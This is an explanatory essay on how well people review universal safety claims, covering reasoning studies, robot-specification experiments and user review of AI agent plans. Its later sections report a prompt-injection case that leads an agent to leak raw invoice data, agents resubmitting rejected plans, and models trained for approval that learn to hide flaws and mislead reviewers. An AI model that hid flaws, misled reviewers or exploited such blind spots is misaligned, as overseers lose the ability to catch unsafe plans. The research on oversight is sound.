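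The mistake has two possible explanations. In *Do ducks lay eggs?*, an earlier study of 28 Princeton students with similar results, Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues suggested that people know the exceptions but may not think of them at the right moment. This fits the sampling account. The later paper argues that people save effort by judging the generic "ducks lay eggs" instead of the universal claim. That better explains why some people still made the error after being reminded of the exceptions, since male ducks don't make the generic false. Both explanations could be true, because the reminder did halve the error.

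A reviewer could make either mistake with "the agent never sends patient data outside the hospital". If the agent's whole purpose is to keep records in order, keeping them inside the hospital may seem part of its nature, much as laying eggs is part of a duck's. The reviewer may then accept the claim as a description of what such an agent does, despite knowing that a maintenance routine copies files to an outside server. This is an extrapolation, because most of the statements in these experiments were about familiar animals and objects, and none contained "always" or "never".

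### When the general claim seems safer than the special one

If all ravens are black, then all young jungle ravens are black, so the general claim cannot be more likely than the narrower one. Yet people often judge the general claim more likely. Jönsson and Hampton (2006), in *The inverse conjunction fallacy*, found that people often believed a statement about all sofas, for example, but not the same statement about all uncomfortable handmade sofas. Even when they believed both, they tended to be more confident of the general one. The error persisted when people could compare the statements side by side. According to Leslie and colleagues, participants in one of these studies still judged the general statement more likely 46% of the time under that condition.

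One plausible explanation is that "sofas" brings an ordinary sofa to mind, while "uncomfortable handmade sofas" makes people think of odd ones that might be exceptions. "All sofas" included those odd ones too, but people hadn't thought of them. Another explanation, from Leslie and colleagues' theory, is that people read both statements as generics. Black could be the normal colour for ravens even if young jungle ravens were brown.

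The wording of a safety claim could therefore affect whether reviewers accept it. A reviewer might be confident that a robot never enters the loading bay, but much less confident that it never enters when a pallet blocks its usual route and its battery is low. The general claim covers that case too, so the reviewer should be at least as doubtful about the general claim as about the specific one.

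### Missing causes and hopeful schedules

People also fail to notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram estimated that "other" would account for about 8% of failures. Another version left out three branches that had together accounted for 39%, so the share for "other" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Some people may have moved a missing cause to a related branch, such as an ignition fault to the battery, but that is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Professional mechanics also badly underestimated how much was missing.

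These readers were given most of the possible causes and did not have to imagine them, yet they treated the incomplete list as nearly complete. A reviewer who receives a plan with a tidy list of risks could make the same mistake. If the AI system that proposed the plan also wrote the list, it has influenced which failures the reviewer considers.

People can imagine a bad outcome and still not take it into account. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times*, Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) asked people to describe how a task might go badly before predicting when they would finish it. The pessimistic scenarios had little effect on the predictions, apparently because people found them implausible.

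Reviewers who dismissed implausible scenarios in this way would miss rare counterexamples, such as the warehouse robot's unsafe routes. However, the finding may not apply to people reviewing someone else's plan. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would.

### Testing where one expects a yes

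Reviewers can often test cases as well as imagine them, by running a simulation, trying an input or asking what the system would do in a given situation. They then have to choose which cases to test. The classic experiment on this kind of choice is Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task of 1960. Participants are told that 2-4-6 obeys a rule the experimenter has in mind. They try to work out the rule by proposing other sequences of three numbers and learning whether each one obeys it. Many suspect that the rule is "even numbers going up in twos" and try 10-12-14 or 16-18-20. The answer is yes every time, and they become more confident. But the rule is "ascending numbers", and trying 5-10-15 would have shown them that their guess was too narrow.

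Psychologists long took this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's beliefs. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987) objected in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They called 10-12-14 a positive test, one where the hypothesis predicts a yes. If the answer is no, the test refutes the hypothesis. People who rely on positive tests are therefore not necessarily avoiding evidence against their hypotheses, and such tests are often the best way to find it.

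For example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 joints in a pipe network leak, and an inspector hypothesizes that these are the 100 oldest. In fact, only 80 of the oldest joints leak, along with 20 newer ones, so the hypothesis is wrong about 20 old joints and 20 newer ones. Checking an old joint reveals a mistake 20% of the time (20 out of 100), and checking a newer one about 2% of the time (20 out of 900). In general, if the hypothesis and the truth each cover a share h of all instances, including a share e that the other does not cover, a positive test refutes the hypothesis with probability e/h and a negative test with probability e/(1 − h). Positive tests are therefore more informative whenever h is less than a half, as it usually is when people try to explain something uncommon.

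In the 2-4-6 task, the participants' hypothesis is narrower than the experimenter's rule, so every sequence that fits the hypothesis also obeys the rule. Positive tests, which use only sequences that fit the hypothesis, therefore always get a yes and can't reveal the sequences that the hypothesis wrongly excludes.

Reviewers of safety claims can be in the same position. The inspector might have to check the claim "no joint leaks" when 80% of the old joints do leak. An inspector who starts by asking where the network works well will check newer joints, only about 2% of which leak, and five checks will find a leak about 11% of the time. An inspector who starts by asking where the network might leak, and checks five old joints, will almost certainly find one. Both use positive tests, but the first inspector tests cases that ought to work and the second tests cases that ought to fail. If reviewers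 mostly consider cases that ought to work, this could contribute to affirmation bias, the tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is.

Teasley and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, found that software testers relied heavily on positive tests, which use inputs the program was specified to handle, and neglected inputs outside the specification. For example, a tester checking a booking form might enter several ordinary dates but never try 31 February. This tendency was weaker among more expert testers. The study is closer to AI oversight than most laboratory reasoning tasks, because the testers were checking a machine's behaviour against a specification. But they were looking for bugs, not deciding whether a program would always behave safely.

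A person's choice of test doesn't by itself show what result they hope for. Cowley-Cunningham (2015), in *Hypothesis Falsification in the 2-4-6 Number Sequence Test*, stresses that someone can try 10-12-14 expecting it to break the rule, or 5-10-15 expecting the "no" that their hypothesis predicts. Many earlier studies did not record what people expected, so they may have mislabelled attempts at refutation as attempts at confirmation. In Cowley-Cunningham's five experiments, people tried to refute a hypothesis when it belonged to an imaginary other participant. This fits Neth and Johnson-Laird's suspicion that people search more when they evaluate someone else's conclusion. However, reviewers may search less when a plan comes from an AI system they have come to trust.

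### When people think of threats instead

People do not always imagine that things will go well. A person walking home down a dark street may think of little except being attacked. In Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Jonathan Phillips, who worked on the original study of immoral actions and possibility, suggests that people switch between two ways of thinking. He says that one governs their own actions and their thoughts about people close to them, while the other lets them consider the bad things that others might do. He argues that it would be "a terrible idea" never to consider that something bad could happen to you. Phillips was proposing a way to interpret the results, and the experiments had not tested it.

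Research on risk gives stronger evidence that some dangers come readily to mind. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) found that people thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma did, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. In *Overrepresentation of Extreme Events in Decision Making Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argue that people sample extreme outcomes more often than their frequency warrants because such outcomes matter most to a decision. On this account, a very harmful case should come to mind more easily than a merely inconvenient one. This is nearly the opposite of what happened with flubbing.

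The ducks experiments support the same conclusion. People rejected "all sharks attack swimmers", but they accepted such statements without "all" 77% of the time, even though few members of the group do the dangerous thing. In the earlier Princeton study, students accepted 68% of such statements, though they estimated on average that only 36% of the group had the dangerous property. A few alarming instances are apparently enough to shape how people think of the whole group. Neither study tested the usual form of a safety claim, such as "no sharks attack swimmers", which one remembered attack would refute.

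A tendency to imagine threats would help reviewers a great deal. If harmful cases in the earlier calculation had 20 times the weight of harmless ones, instead of a twentieth, a reviewer who imagined five cases would think of a harmful one about 60% of the time. But vividness is a poor guide to which harms a particular plan allows. A reviewer who has read about an AI agent deleting a company's files will probably look for deletions, and may not think of a backup that quietly copies patient records to the wrong server.

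## How well do people check rules meant to keep a robot safe?

Most of the experiments described so far used statements about nurses, cigarettes or ducks. Two studies from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory came much closer to a safety reviewer's task, and they are the most direct tests of whether people can check a universal claim about a machine's behaviour. Volunteers read a set of rules for a robot, looked at a map and said whether a robot that obeyed the rules would always win a simple game. To win, the robot had to stay away from its opponents and finish a task, so the volunteers were judging a safety property and a liveness property together.

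### Rules that people are supposed to be able to read

The rules were in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic in which G and F can have time intervals. G[0,10](speed < 2) means that the speed is below 2 at every moment from time 0 to 10, and F[0,10](speed < 2) means that it is below 2 at least once in that period. The language is still widely used. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, calls it popular, and *STeP* (2026) uses it to specify actions for robots that run on vision-language models, AI models that take in both images and text.

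Software can check whether a given route obeys such a formula. Many researchers also claim that people can read the formulas and therefore understand what a robot will do. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited social science to support their methods, but none of the 25 reported an experiment in which anyone but the authors tried to interpret the specifications.

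One of the simpler formulas that Siu and colleagues quote from this literature is

(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃),

where φ₁ is G[470,491](z < 1.69), φ₂ is G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31) and φ₃ is F[473,491](y < 10.54). In words, if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then v_y must be at least 3.31 the whole time from 473 to 490. Otherwise, y must be below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491. Every part has an exact meaning, and the translation into English is mechanical. It is still hard to picture what a machine that obeys the formula would do, let alone everything it might do. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being interpretable to humans.

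### The capture-the-flag study

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, most of them from a pool of volunteers from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. Each person judged 30 pairs of a map and a specification, drawn at random from a set of 60. The robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without being caught by opponents, who never moved. There were three possible answers:

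- The specification is valid, because the robot wins on every route that obeys it.
- It is invalid, because no route can obey it.
- It is invalid, because the robot can obey it and still lose.

On average, the volunteers judged 13.6 of the 30 specifications correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would have scored about 33%, so the volunteers understood something about the specifications. But they would have done slightly better on average by answering "valid" every time, which would have scored about 50% because half of the specifications were valid.

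The volunteers were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about ones that allowed the robot to lose, by a large margin in both cases. Random guessing would not produce this difference, because two of the three answers were wrong for either kind of specification. The difference suggests that volunteers tended to answer "valid" whatever the specification allowed, which is the affirmation bias. The size of the bias is a little uncertain, because some volunteers may have been wrong about a losing specification by answering that no route could obey it, which is not the same as approving it.

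Siu and colleagues expected people to do better with formats that were easier to read. They showed some specifications as raw formulas, some as English text with one condition per line, and some as decision trees, which many AI researchers consider easy to interpret. People preferred the English text, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols are unlikely to be the main problem. More complex specifications weren't detectably harder either, but even the longest had only 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News that the specifications were no more than a paragraph of text, much less than a real system would need.

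People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak, at 0.28. The 13 most familiar were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence could not help anyone decide which approvals to check again. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. However, Siu and colleagues point out that people who work with specifications seldom check them by hand in this way.

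### Stopping at one winning route

Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a single winning route instead of considering every route, which would explain the pattern of errors. A reviewer who stops at the first winning route will correctly answer "valid" when every permitted route wins, but may give the same answer when some permitted routes win and others lose. People make a similar mistake with syllogisms when they accept a conclusion because it is true in their first mental model. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiment did not record which routes people considered.

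A small example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a grid has seven columns, numbered 0 to 6 from the left, and five rows, numbered 0 to 4 from the bottom. The robot starts in the bottom left corner, its target is the bottom right corner, and an opponent stands halfway between them. At each step, the robot moves one square up, down, left or right, or waits. It wins if it reaches the target within 12 steps without coming within one square of the opponent, even diagonally. Rows 2 to 4 are therefore safe, but the robot loses if it enters columns 2 to 4 in row 0 or 1.

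The proposed specification is

F[0,4](the robot is in row 2) and F[0,12](the robot is at the target).

The specification only requires the robot to be in row 2 at some point during the first four steps. A reviewer will probably imagine the robot going up two squares, crossing along row 2 and coming down to the target, which takes 10 steps and wins. The robot could instead go up two squares, come back down one, cross along row 1 right beside the opponent and then drop to the target. That route also takes 10 steps and obeys the specification, but the robot loses.

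A reviewer who notices this might require the robot to stay in row 2 while it crosses:

G[2,8](the robot is in row 2) and F[0,12](the robot is at the target).

The robot must now go straight up to row 2 and stay there until step 8, which gives it exactly enough time to cross. The direct route still wins, and the specification no longer allows the losing route along row 1. But the specification is still invalid, because the robot could cross only as far as column 4, wait there for two steps and then move down at step 9, which brings it diagonally next to the opponent. It would still reach the target at step 12. If a route ends when the robot reaches the target, 205 routes obey this specification and 60 of them lose.

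In all 60, the robot wastes two steps in row 2 by waiting or doubling back. A reviewer who pictures the robot heading straight for its target will not think of any of them. The reviewer would also have some reason to feel confident after just finding and fixing a mistake.

### Making people draw the routes

If people make mistakes because they stop at one winning route, making them look at more might help. To test this, Hurley and colleagues had three groups of people judge ten specifications each. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid", and for one of these groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification. The third group, the control, drew nothing.

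| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

These scores are much higher than the 45% in the earlier capture-the-flag study, but people now had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would have scored 50%. Overall, the volunteers beat guessing by about 15 points, compared with 12 in the earlier study. Hurley and colleagues judged that accuracy of 60% to 70% would be unacceptable for most real uses.

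Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent, but accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the groups. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, because each group had only 13 to 15 people after the researchers left out eight who seemed to have given up. Compared with no drawing, drawing with feedback had a 95% confidence interval from about 6 points worse to 16 points better, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations.

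The drawings show that many people had trouble working out what the specifications allowed. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification. Some missed a time limit by one step, while others ignored whole parts of the specification. In the group with feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 routes.

But the most worrying errors came from people who understood the rules well enough to construct winning routes and then drew the wrong conclusion from them. When people wrongly called an invalid specification valid, the routes they drew were more likely to obey it than the routes of people who answered correctly. Someone could make the same mistake with the repaired specification in the grid example. The robot wins if it takes the direct route, waits one step before crossing, or pauses directly above the target, but the specification also allows routes on which it loses.

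The same result implies that some people who rightly answered "invalid" supported their answer with a losing route that the specification did not allow. Such a route is not a counterexample, so an engineer who tried to fix the specification by ruling it out would leave the real problem in place.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing routes may have narrowed people's attention to a few possibilities. The task's rules could also have contributed, because anyone leaning towards "valid" had to look for favourable cases, which left less time to look for a losing one.

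The affirmation bias, which one robot study strongly supported, did not clearly recur in the other. There was no detectable difference in how accurately people judged valid and invalid specifications. Differences between the studies might explain this. Hurley and colleagues used a different game and longer specifications, offered two answers instead of three, and collected ten judgments per person instead of 30. In the drawing groups, "invalid" also took less drawing than "valid", which may have tempted tired volunteers to choose it, but that cannot explain the control group's answers.

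A few volunteers did search for counterexamples. One imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is a good way to test a safety property. If the robot couldn't be caught, the volunteer then checked whether it could reach the goal in time. Taken literally, this is the wrong check for liveness, because a robot that can reach the goal in time may also be free to wander until time runs out. The volunteer also needed to check whether the robot could fail to reach the goal in time.

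### When people misread the rules

A reviewer who misreads a rule will look for counterexamples among the wrong cases. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied such misreadings in linear temporal logic, which has operators like G and F but no numerical time intervals. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, even though some of the audience knew the logic.

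The researchers asked people to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. Most of the questions were about a panel with three coloured lights. A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, used similar questions and collected more than 3,000 responses. Its participants included 24 people recruited through a research symposium on temporal logic. The table combines results from both studies. The questions varied between groups, so small differences mean little.

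| Group | Errors reading formulas | Errors writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 24 people recruited through the symposium | 20% | 34% |
| 31 engineering students before a lecture on the logic | 48% | 66% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them in every group. Even people recruited through a specialist symposium wrote a third of their formulas incorrectly, although many of them had a 15-minute limit. They also had to answer questions about a less common version of the logic, which covers sequences that end.

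The most dangerous common mistake is probably overlooking a missing "always". The formula "if red is on, then red is on three steps later" applies only to the first moment unless it starts with G, which means "always", but many people read it as applying all the time. Suppose a warehouse robot has the rule "if a person is in the aisle, the robot is stationary at the next step", with no G. A reviewer who mentally adds the "always" will approve it, but the rule doesn't cover people who walk into the aisle after the first moment.

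Mistakes about "until" are more common in some groups but often less dangerous. In this logic, "red is on until green is on" guarantees that green eventually comes on. About half of the 57 students, and 9 of 11 in a later round, wrongly thought that red could stay on forever. A reviewer who makes this mistake may reject a safe specification because they imagine a case that it rules out.

Another mistake is failing to restrict what happens before the event that a formula describes. When asked to write that red is on exactly once, several people wrote that red is on at some point and stays off after that. This is also true of a red light that flashes 20 times and then stops. In the follow-up study, 14 people made this mistake, including some recruited through the symposium. The same mistake in a rule meant to let a robot enter the loading bay exactly once could allow any number of earlier visits.

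Greenman and colleagues also asked people whether a particular sequence of lights obeyed a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that people did better than the volunteers in the robot study, but had more trouble when the sequence broke the formula than when it obeyed it. This pattern resembles the affirmation bias but is weaker. They had to check only one sequence, so they couldn't have missed a violation by failing to imagine the right case.

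Misreadings probably explain only some of the errors in the robot studies. Siu and colleagues' volunteers did no better when they read the rules in English, and Hurley and colleagues used only F and G, so nobody in their study could have misread "until". The wording of formal rules can also affect how well people understand them. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues found that people understood the commonly used patterns of one requirements language well, but they warn against assuming that a requirement's intuitive meaning matches its formal one.

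### Trained readers of Z

Earlier studies used Z, a notation that describes software in terms of sets and logic. Their participants had some training, so the results help show how much of the trouble comes from inexperience. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, reports four experiments with 120 academics, students and computing professionals, who had used Z for 4.6 years on average.

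One of the problems came from a nuclear reactor control program. Under its specification, if the cooler's temperature is above the maximum, the status report is not "Ok". People were told that the report was not "Ok" and asked what they could conclude about the temperature. The correct answer is nothing, because the specification doesn't rule out other causes. In the hardest versions of this kind of problem, up to 45% of people drew a conclusion that did not follow.

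Overall, people answered 90% of these "if" problems correctly when the content was realistic and 79% when it was about abstract shapes and colours. In the other experiments, however, people often did better with abstract material. Experience had a clearer effect. If a rule says that Q is true whenever P is true, and Q is false, then P must be false too. In Vinter and colleagues' statistical model, an expert with realistic material has a 96% chance of drawing this conclusion, while a novice with abstract material has about a 60% chance.

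Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1997) ran a separate experiment that is closer to the form of a safety claim. In *Quantified reasoning in formal specification*, they gave trained computing scientists syllogisms written in Z, a formal notation. The scientists made many of the errors that people make with "all" and "some" in everyday language, so a precise language alone does not prevent these errors.

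Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested students taking a course in specification and verification. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, the students were right 89% of the time about what symbols meant, 79% of the time about logical implications and 63% of the time about incomplete operations. They were better at recognising the notation than at working out what followed from it, which is the skill that matters for a safety review.

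People reading Z still did better overall than the volunteers in the robot studies. Training is one likely reason. Another is that most of the Z problems required a single inference from a few statements, while validating a robot's rules required considering every route the rules allowed. No experiment has tested the same trained people on both kinds of task, so it is unclear how much each reason contributes.

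### From grid games to real reviews

Most of the volunteers in the robot studies were beginners who had learned the notation shortly before using it. In Hurley and colleagues' study, only seven people rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3 out of 5. Neither study included people who had spent years working with a particular robot. Such people might know how it tends to go wrong, and that knowledge could matter more than skill in logic.

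The games were simple, which should have made the task easier. The opponents stood still, the map was small and the definition of winning was exact. Reviewers of a warehouse robot would have to deal with moving people, faulty sensors and disagreements about what counts as safe. But they could also run simulations, ask colleagues and spend days on a specification rather than the few minutes the volunteers took. The volunteers worked by reading and thinking, with at most a tool for drawing routes, so a well-equipped team might do better.

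The stakes were low as well. Siu and colleagues paid 67 cents for each correct answer, and Hurley and colleagues paid two dollars. Volunteers lost no more by approving a losing specification than by rejecting a winning one, whereas an engineer who approves a dangerous robot may cause an injury. Fear of causing an injury could make real reviewers search harder, but a deadline or pressure from a manager could make them search less carefully.

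Both studies came from the same laboratory and share an author, and nobody appears to have published a replication of either by late 2026. Their shared result, that people are poor at this task, is consistent with decades of research on reasoning. The evidence for the affirmation bias is weaker. A larger experiment could test it by giving everyone the same specifications and two possible answers that require equal work.

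Real reviewers would also see a different mix of plans. Half of the specifications in the capture-the-flag study were invalid, so approving everything led to a poor score. If only one plan in a hundred were unsafe, a reviewer who approved everything would be right 99% of the time, and no one could tell from that score that the reviewer was unable to catch unsafe plans.

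## Do people who review AI plans catch the unsafe ones?

The volunteers in the robot studies worked on small grids with exact rules. Many people now do a similar task with less exact rules every day, because AI agents that write code, book travel or move files often show users a plan before starting or ask permission before a risky step. Researchers have begun to measure how well users do this. They have tested judgments such as whether a plan would give the right result or whether a single action was acceptable, but not the harder judgment of whether a plan would always respect a constraint.

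### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using a simulated assistant that ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time. For each of six everyday tasks, the assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Three of the plans were faulty. One put the two currency transactions the user wanted into a single step, although the assistant could perform only one action per step. About half of the participants could edit the plans. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome.

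The 127 people who could not edit the plans trusted both the faulty plans and the correct ones 87% of the time (calculated from the published averages). Being able to edit the plans didn't help people judge which ones to trust, and on average their edits made all three correct plans worse.

This trust was sometimes less misplaced than it sounds. In a task about a credit card debt, the assistant got the right result about three quarters of the time despite its faulty plan, but the unedited currency plan never worked. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but when the assistant carried it out without help, it succeeded only about 5% of the time, mostly because it chose an unsuitable itinerary. Nobody could have caught that mistake by reading the plan, because the assistant made it while carrying the plan out.

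*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a question could make people more critical. Its 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors such as a missing step. Before the final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step, and others had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, although people thought the "what if" question was more helpful. This is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve reviews by making people imagine alternatives, but the "what if" question was about changing the plan, not about the different ways the same plan could unfold.

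### Harmless steps that add up

An action can look harmless and still break a rule because of what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

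Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Different groups saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% |
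| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence at all. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. The short description left out the user's restriction, so the 55% figure reflects a poor prompt as well as poor judgment. Even when the display contained everything they needed, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

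These reviewers also had an advantage over someone who checks a plan in advance. They were judging a single case that had mostly already happened, and the two better displays showed them its history. A reviewer with only the plan has no log and would have to imagine the case in which raw data ends up in the report.

A detailed record doesn't guarantee a good review either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to work with an agent that showed its plan, actions and browser screenshots. One task was to find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site. Accepting the agent's list as complete means accepting a universal claim, that no tuna appetizer on the site is missing from it. Only one of ten attempts produced the correct list. In most of the attempts the researchers counted as wrong, the agent had not scrolled through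 the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible.

The team then designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. They were also more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Across the team's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process.

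### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which are requests to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

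The approval rate alone can't show whether users catch unsafe requests. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, which is more than these users do, and a reviewer who read nothing would approve 100%. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A high rate also doesn't show that users have come to trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approvals may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

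To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, someone has to show them requests known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers who believed they were in a general coding study. In each session, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

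Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, and people who approved them probably would not have noticed a subtle problem. In its earlier post, Anthropic said the classifier was no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

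Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents and 3% of the permission requests. Anthropic doesn't give their reasons, and a user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. The prompts may also give users too little information to judge what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the most common kind of prompt shows only a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but a user who approves it is approving whatever the script contains.

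### How much an imperfect review helps

Suppose 10 of 100 plans are unsafe, and a reviewer approves 90% of the safe plans and 60% of the unsafe ones. These rates are close to those of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the short description. The reviewer approves 81 safe plans and 6 unsafe ones, so about 7% of the 87 approved plans are unsafe, compared with 10% before the review. The reviewer rejects the other 13 plans, 9 of which are safe.

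More generally, if a share u of plans is unsafe, and the reviewer approves a share a of the safe plans and a share b of the unsafe ones, the unsafe share of the approved plans is

ub / (ub + (1 − u)a).

The benefit of review depends on the ratio b/a. In the example, the ratio is two thirds, which reduces the odds that a plan is unsafe from 1:9 to 1:13.5. With the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the ratio was about 0.28, which would reduce the unsafe share from 10% to about 3%. The ratio was about 1 for He and colleagues' participants who could not edit the plans. If they had approved every plan they trusted, the share of faulty plans would have stayed about the same.

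Rejection is not always final, however. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies a request. Suppose that the agent can submit up to three versions of an unsafe plan, that each version is still unsafe, and that the reviewer judges each one independently. The chance that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%.

A safe plan would have a 99.9% chance of passing. If the agent resubmitted every rejected plan in this way, about 9.4% of the plans that eventually passed would be unsafe, and the review would have achieved almost nothing.

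This calculation is pessimistic because a rejection may lead the agent to fix the plan, especially if the reviewer explains what is wrong, and because a reviewer who has spotted a flaw once will probably spot it again. But a revision can also remove whatever made the reviewer suspicious without removing the danger, which makes the reviewer more likely to approve the plan than the first time.

### When training rewards approval

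Training can have a similar effect on a much larger scale, even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone. If a model is rewarded whenever people approve its work, it learns to avoid the mistakes they notice but gets no signal about the ones they miss. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the remaining errors will therefore be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

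Suppose that, in the example of the 100 plans, five of the ten unsafe plans have obvious flaws and the other five have subtle ones. The reviewer approves one of the plans with obvious flaws and all five with subtle flaws, which makes six unsafe approvals, as before. If training eliminates the obvious flaws, only five plans are unsafe, which is an improvement. But the reviewer now catches none of them, and a record with no unsafe plans caught could make the AI look safer than it is.

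The outcome is worse if the model sometimes learns to hide a flaw instead of fixing it. If two of the five obvious flaws became subtle and the other three disappeared, the model would produce fewer unsafe plans, but the reviewer would approve seven of them, one more than before training.

Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents that do safety research, where they expect human judgment to be systematically flawed and even experts may disagree about what counts as good work. By contrast, everyone can agree that a genuine counterexample refutes a universal claim about a plan, but this helps only if someone finds one. If reviewers consistently overlook the same kinds of case, training for approval will favour plans that go wrong in those cases. This argument is weaker if learning to avoid obvious dangers also makes a model less likely to create subtle ones. Bowkis and colleagues discuss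 this kind of generalisation as a possible solution, but point out that it is hard to confirm without a reliable way to judge the difficult cases.

In an early test, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn human approval on difficult questions and programming problems, then asked people to judge the answers within a time limit (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). Training made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks, and people accepted more wrong answers.

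People can miss a plausible error and still be confident in their verdict. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete short tasks with a coding agent. The researchers had planted defects in some of the agent's code that the supplied checks did not detect. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Because the defects were planted, the experiment doesn't show that training produces them, but it does show that there are errors reviewers miss, which training could select for.

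### Reviewers can learn and run tests

These experiments may underestimate what reviewers can do, because professionals learn from their mistakes, specialise in particular kinds of system, and can test a plan as well as read it. Dissanayake and colleagues' results partly support this. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

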